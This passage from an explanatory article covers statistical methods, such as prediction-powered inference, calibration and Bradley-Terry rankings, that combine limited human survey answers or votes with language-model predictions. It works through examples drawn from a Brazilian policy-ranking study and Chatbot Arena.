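With λ = 0 the model has no influence, and with λ = 1 its predictions count in full. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ if the respondents are a random sample, because the bias in the first term cancels the bias in the second. But an unbiased estimate can still be noisy. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, give the condition under which the method beats using the human answers alone:

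λ² × variance of predictions / N + variance of (answer − λ × prediction) / n < variance of answers / n,

where n is the number of respondents and N the number of others.

In the example, suppose the model is right about 70 of the 100 respondents, similar to the accuracy in Brazil. It wrongly predicts clean energy for 21 people and pharmacies for 9. The table shows what each method would give.

| Method | Share for clean energy | Standard error |
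|---|---|---|
| 100 people only | 48.0% | 5.0 points |
| Pooling | 60.7% | 1.5 points, ignoring the bias |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 50.0% | 5.6 points |
| Correction with λ = 0.39 | 48.8% | 4.6 points |

Giving full weight to a model that is right 70% of the time makes the estimate less precise than ignoring the model. The best weight in this case is 0.39, which makes a sample of 100 people as informative as a sample of 119 without the model.

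With unlimited predictions and the best weight, the effective sample size is 1/(1 − r²) times the actual human sample size, where r is the correlation between people's answers and the predictions for them. If both options are equally popular and the model errs equally often in each direction, r is twice the accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 70% then increases the effective sample size by at most 19%, and an accuracy of 77% increases it by at most 41%. Doubling the effective sample size requires an accuracy of about 85%.

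However, accuracy alone can be misleading. If 70% of people prefer clean energy, a model that predicts clean energy for everyone is right 70% of the time, but its predictions don't distinguish supporters from opponents. If the Brazilian models mostly learned which proposals are popular, they would be of little use for this kind of correction.

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) deals with the same issue when a survey has many questions and a fixed budget for human answers. A model might predict fairly well who would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte but give nearly everyone the same view on banning gas stoves. The gas stove question then needs more human respondents, but the firm has to divide its budget before it has any human answers to compare with the model's.

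### Calibrating synthetic choices

Wang and colleagues correct each synthetic choice instead of the average. They use the human answers to estimate how likely a person is to choose an option, given the model's choice and the options' features. They then replace each synthetic choice with that probability and use the probabilities to estimate the feature weights.

In the clean energy example, 39 of the 60 respondents for whom the model predicted clean energy chose it, or 65%. Of the 40 for whom it predicted pharmacies, nine chose clean energy, or 22.5%. Applying these rates to the other 1,000 people gives

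(620 × 65% + 380 × 22.5%) / 1,000 = 48.9%.

This is close to the result of the weighted correction, because both methods weight the predictions by how informative they proved to be. The two methods give different results when options have many features, because the error may then depend on the features. For example, a model might overstate the appeal of a vaccine's effectiveness but not of its price. Wang and colleagues found that their method performed about as well as prediction-powered inference with few features and better with many.

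On the vaccine survey, the method matched the accuracy of a human-only estimate with 24.9% to 79.8% fewer human answers. The reduction was largest with GPT-4o and prompts for step-by-step reasoning. The method also outperformed the alternatives on a second data set, on choices between sports cars.

*Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and a fourth, goes further by treating everything the model writes, including its reasoning, as possible clues to the human answer. A flexible prediction program learns from the respondents which clues matter, and a correction term removes its errors. On the vaccine survey, this halved the estimation error and reduced the number of human answers needed by over 75%, although the model predicted only 54% of choices correctly.

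The predicted choices alone can't explain such a large saving, because by the formula above, an accuracy of 54% would add less than 1% to the effective sample. Lu and colleagues identify three sources of gain. Only one requires the model to have information about people beyond the recorded features. The other two are the extra unanswered questions and the model's text, which can help the program find complicated patterns in the features. In the vaccine study, the model received no information beyond those features. Running the same program without a language model would show how much of the saving depends on the model.

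In a second test, digital twins predicted purchases 30% of the time, compared with 44% among the people they represented. Every method received the same biased predictions, and the new method again beat the others. The largest saving, over 90%, came from a health insurance study that used accurate predictions from a conventional program. Lu and colleagues prove that their method is never less precise than human answers alone if the researcher chooses at random whom to ask. But the proof concerns large samples, and with a few dozen people the program may learn the wrong clues.

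### Dividing human answers between training and correction

Researchers can't use the same human answers to fine-tune a model and to measure its error, because the model will look more accurate on people whose answers it was trained on. A researcher with 53 respondents therefore has to divide them between the two uses.

Krsteski and colleagues studied this choice with three questions from American surveys: how many calories people ate in a day, how their standard of living compares with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They generated synthetic answers in four ways, two with prompts and two with fine-tuning. Without correction, the average estimates were off by 35% to 86%. With 100 human answers and a tuned weight, the errors fell to between 3% and 5%.

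Much of that improvement came from the 100 people. The tuned weights averaged about 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the final estimates were close to the human averages and adding the model helped little. It increased the effective sample by 14% in the best case, the calorie question with personas based on earlier answers, and by 1% to 7% on average for the four approaches. These gains declined as the number of human answers grew from 50 to 200. With λ = 1, the effective sample shrank by 32% to 43% on average.

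Krsteski and colleagues tested different ways of dividing 1,000 human answers to the calorie question, using between 10% and 80% for fine-tuning and the rest for correction. The error was smallest with 20% for fine-tuning. Larger shares for fine-tuning gave a bigger gain in precision, but with more bias and less certainty. They recommend using most answers for correction, unless the main goal is a better simulator for follow-up questions. The exact split may not apply to rankings, since the test used a single question with a numerical answer.

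The study in Brazil used all of the sample's choices for both fine-tuning and the pooled ranking, which left no independent way to measure the model's error. Holding back some participants' choices from fine-tuning would have allowed a correction, but with only 13 people it would have been very noisy.

Correcting the overall average can also make the estimate for a subgroup less accurate. Correcting a fine-tuned model's calorie estimates reduced the error for six of the seven subgroups but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. The individual synthetic answers stay as biased as before, so researchers can't use them to study who prefers what.

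### Human votes and model judgements in one ranking

Two methods from autumn 2026 apply these ideas to Bradley-Terry rankings. Both combine a limited number of human votes with many language model judgements to rank chatbots, but the statistics would work equally well for policies.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, first remove each model's preference for a position. They add an order effect to the Bradley-Terry formula:

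P(i beats j, with i shown first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(utility of i − utility of j + order effect))).

When i comes second, the program subtracts the order effect instead. Showing at least some pairs in both orders lets the program separate this effect from the preference between proposals. It then finds the scores that the models have in common and uses the human votes to decide how far people share them.

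In the simplest version, people's scores are a multiple of the models' common scores. The human votes then have to determine only one number instead of a separate score for every option, which reduces random error but causes bias if people and models disagree. Cai and colleagues derive an approximate condition for when this helps:

human votes × extra prediction error per vote < (number of options − 2) / 2.

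Because people's scores aren't exactly a multiple of the models' scores, relying on the models leaves some extra error, measured in log loss, even with unlimited data. For 67 proposals, relying on the models helps until the number of human votes reaches 32.5 divided by this error. If the error is 0.01, the limit is 3,250 votes, or about 100 Brazucracia participants. For 20 chatbots, the same error would give a limit of only 900 votes. With enough human votes, any fixed disagreement between people and models makes relying on the models harmful.

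The full method tries several weights for the model judgements and selects the one that best predicts each human vote from the remaining data. In a test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, it used judgements from 21 models to help rank 20 chatbots. With fewer than 800 human votes, the human-only Bradley-Terry fit sometimes had no finite solution, while the combined method already ranked the chatbots well. With only 2,000 model judgements, adding human votes improved the adaptive version but made little difference to the version that relied fully on the models.

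*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the prediction-powered correction instead. In effect, its program corrects each pair's share of wins, as in the clean energy example, and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the corrected shares. With 10,000 votes and 30,000 further prompts judged only by models, the average squared error in the scores of ten chatbots fell by 35.6%, the same reduction as adding about 55% more votes. The program recovered the exact ranking in 36% of trials, up from 29%. The "human" votes in this test came from another AI model, which may agree with the judges more than people would.

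In another simulation, Sargent and colleagues varied the judge's quality and measured how much a platform could save by showing people expensive chatbots less often, without losing precision.

| Judge: share of correct probabilities in the mixture | Cost saving |
|---|---|
| 100% | 52.6% |
| 75% | 40.7% |
| 50% | 14.3% |
| 25% | 2.0% |
| 0% | 0.2% |

The rest of each mixture was misleading predictions. The savings fall faster than the judge's quality, so half-good predictions save much less than half the maximum. Even a very good judge can't replace the votes entirely. The researchers prove that as long as people's choices are partly unpredictable, a platform that stops collecting votes on a pair can't keep estimating that pair's win rate with the usual precision.

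### Which people, and which pairs

All of these corrections depend on how the human answers were collected. Ranking platforms often over-represent close competitors or popular chatbots in the pairs they show. Sargent and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote by the probability of showing that pair, so each vote on a pair shown a fifth as often counts five times as much. When a simulated platform favoured the leading chatbots, their 90% confidence intervals contained the true difference at least 88% of the time for every pair. Standard prediction-powered intervals almost never contained it for at least one pair.

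Weighting pairs does not correct for an unrepresentative sample of people. Brazucracia selected its pairs at random, but its participants were volunteers, so a ranking corrected for the model's bias would still describe only the kind of people who visit such a site. Lu and colleagues extend their method to unrepresentative samples by giving more weight to under-represented people. This works for recorded traits such as age and education, but not for an unrecorded one such as interest in politics, which probably affects both who visits a policy website and what they choose there.
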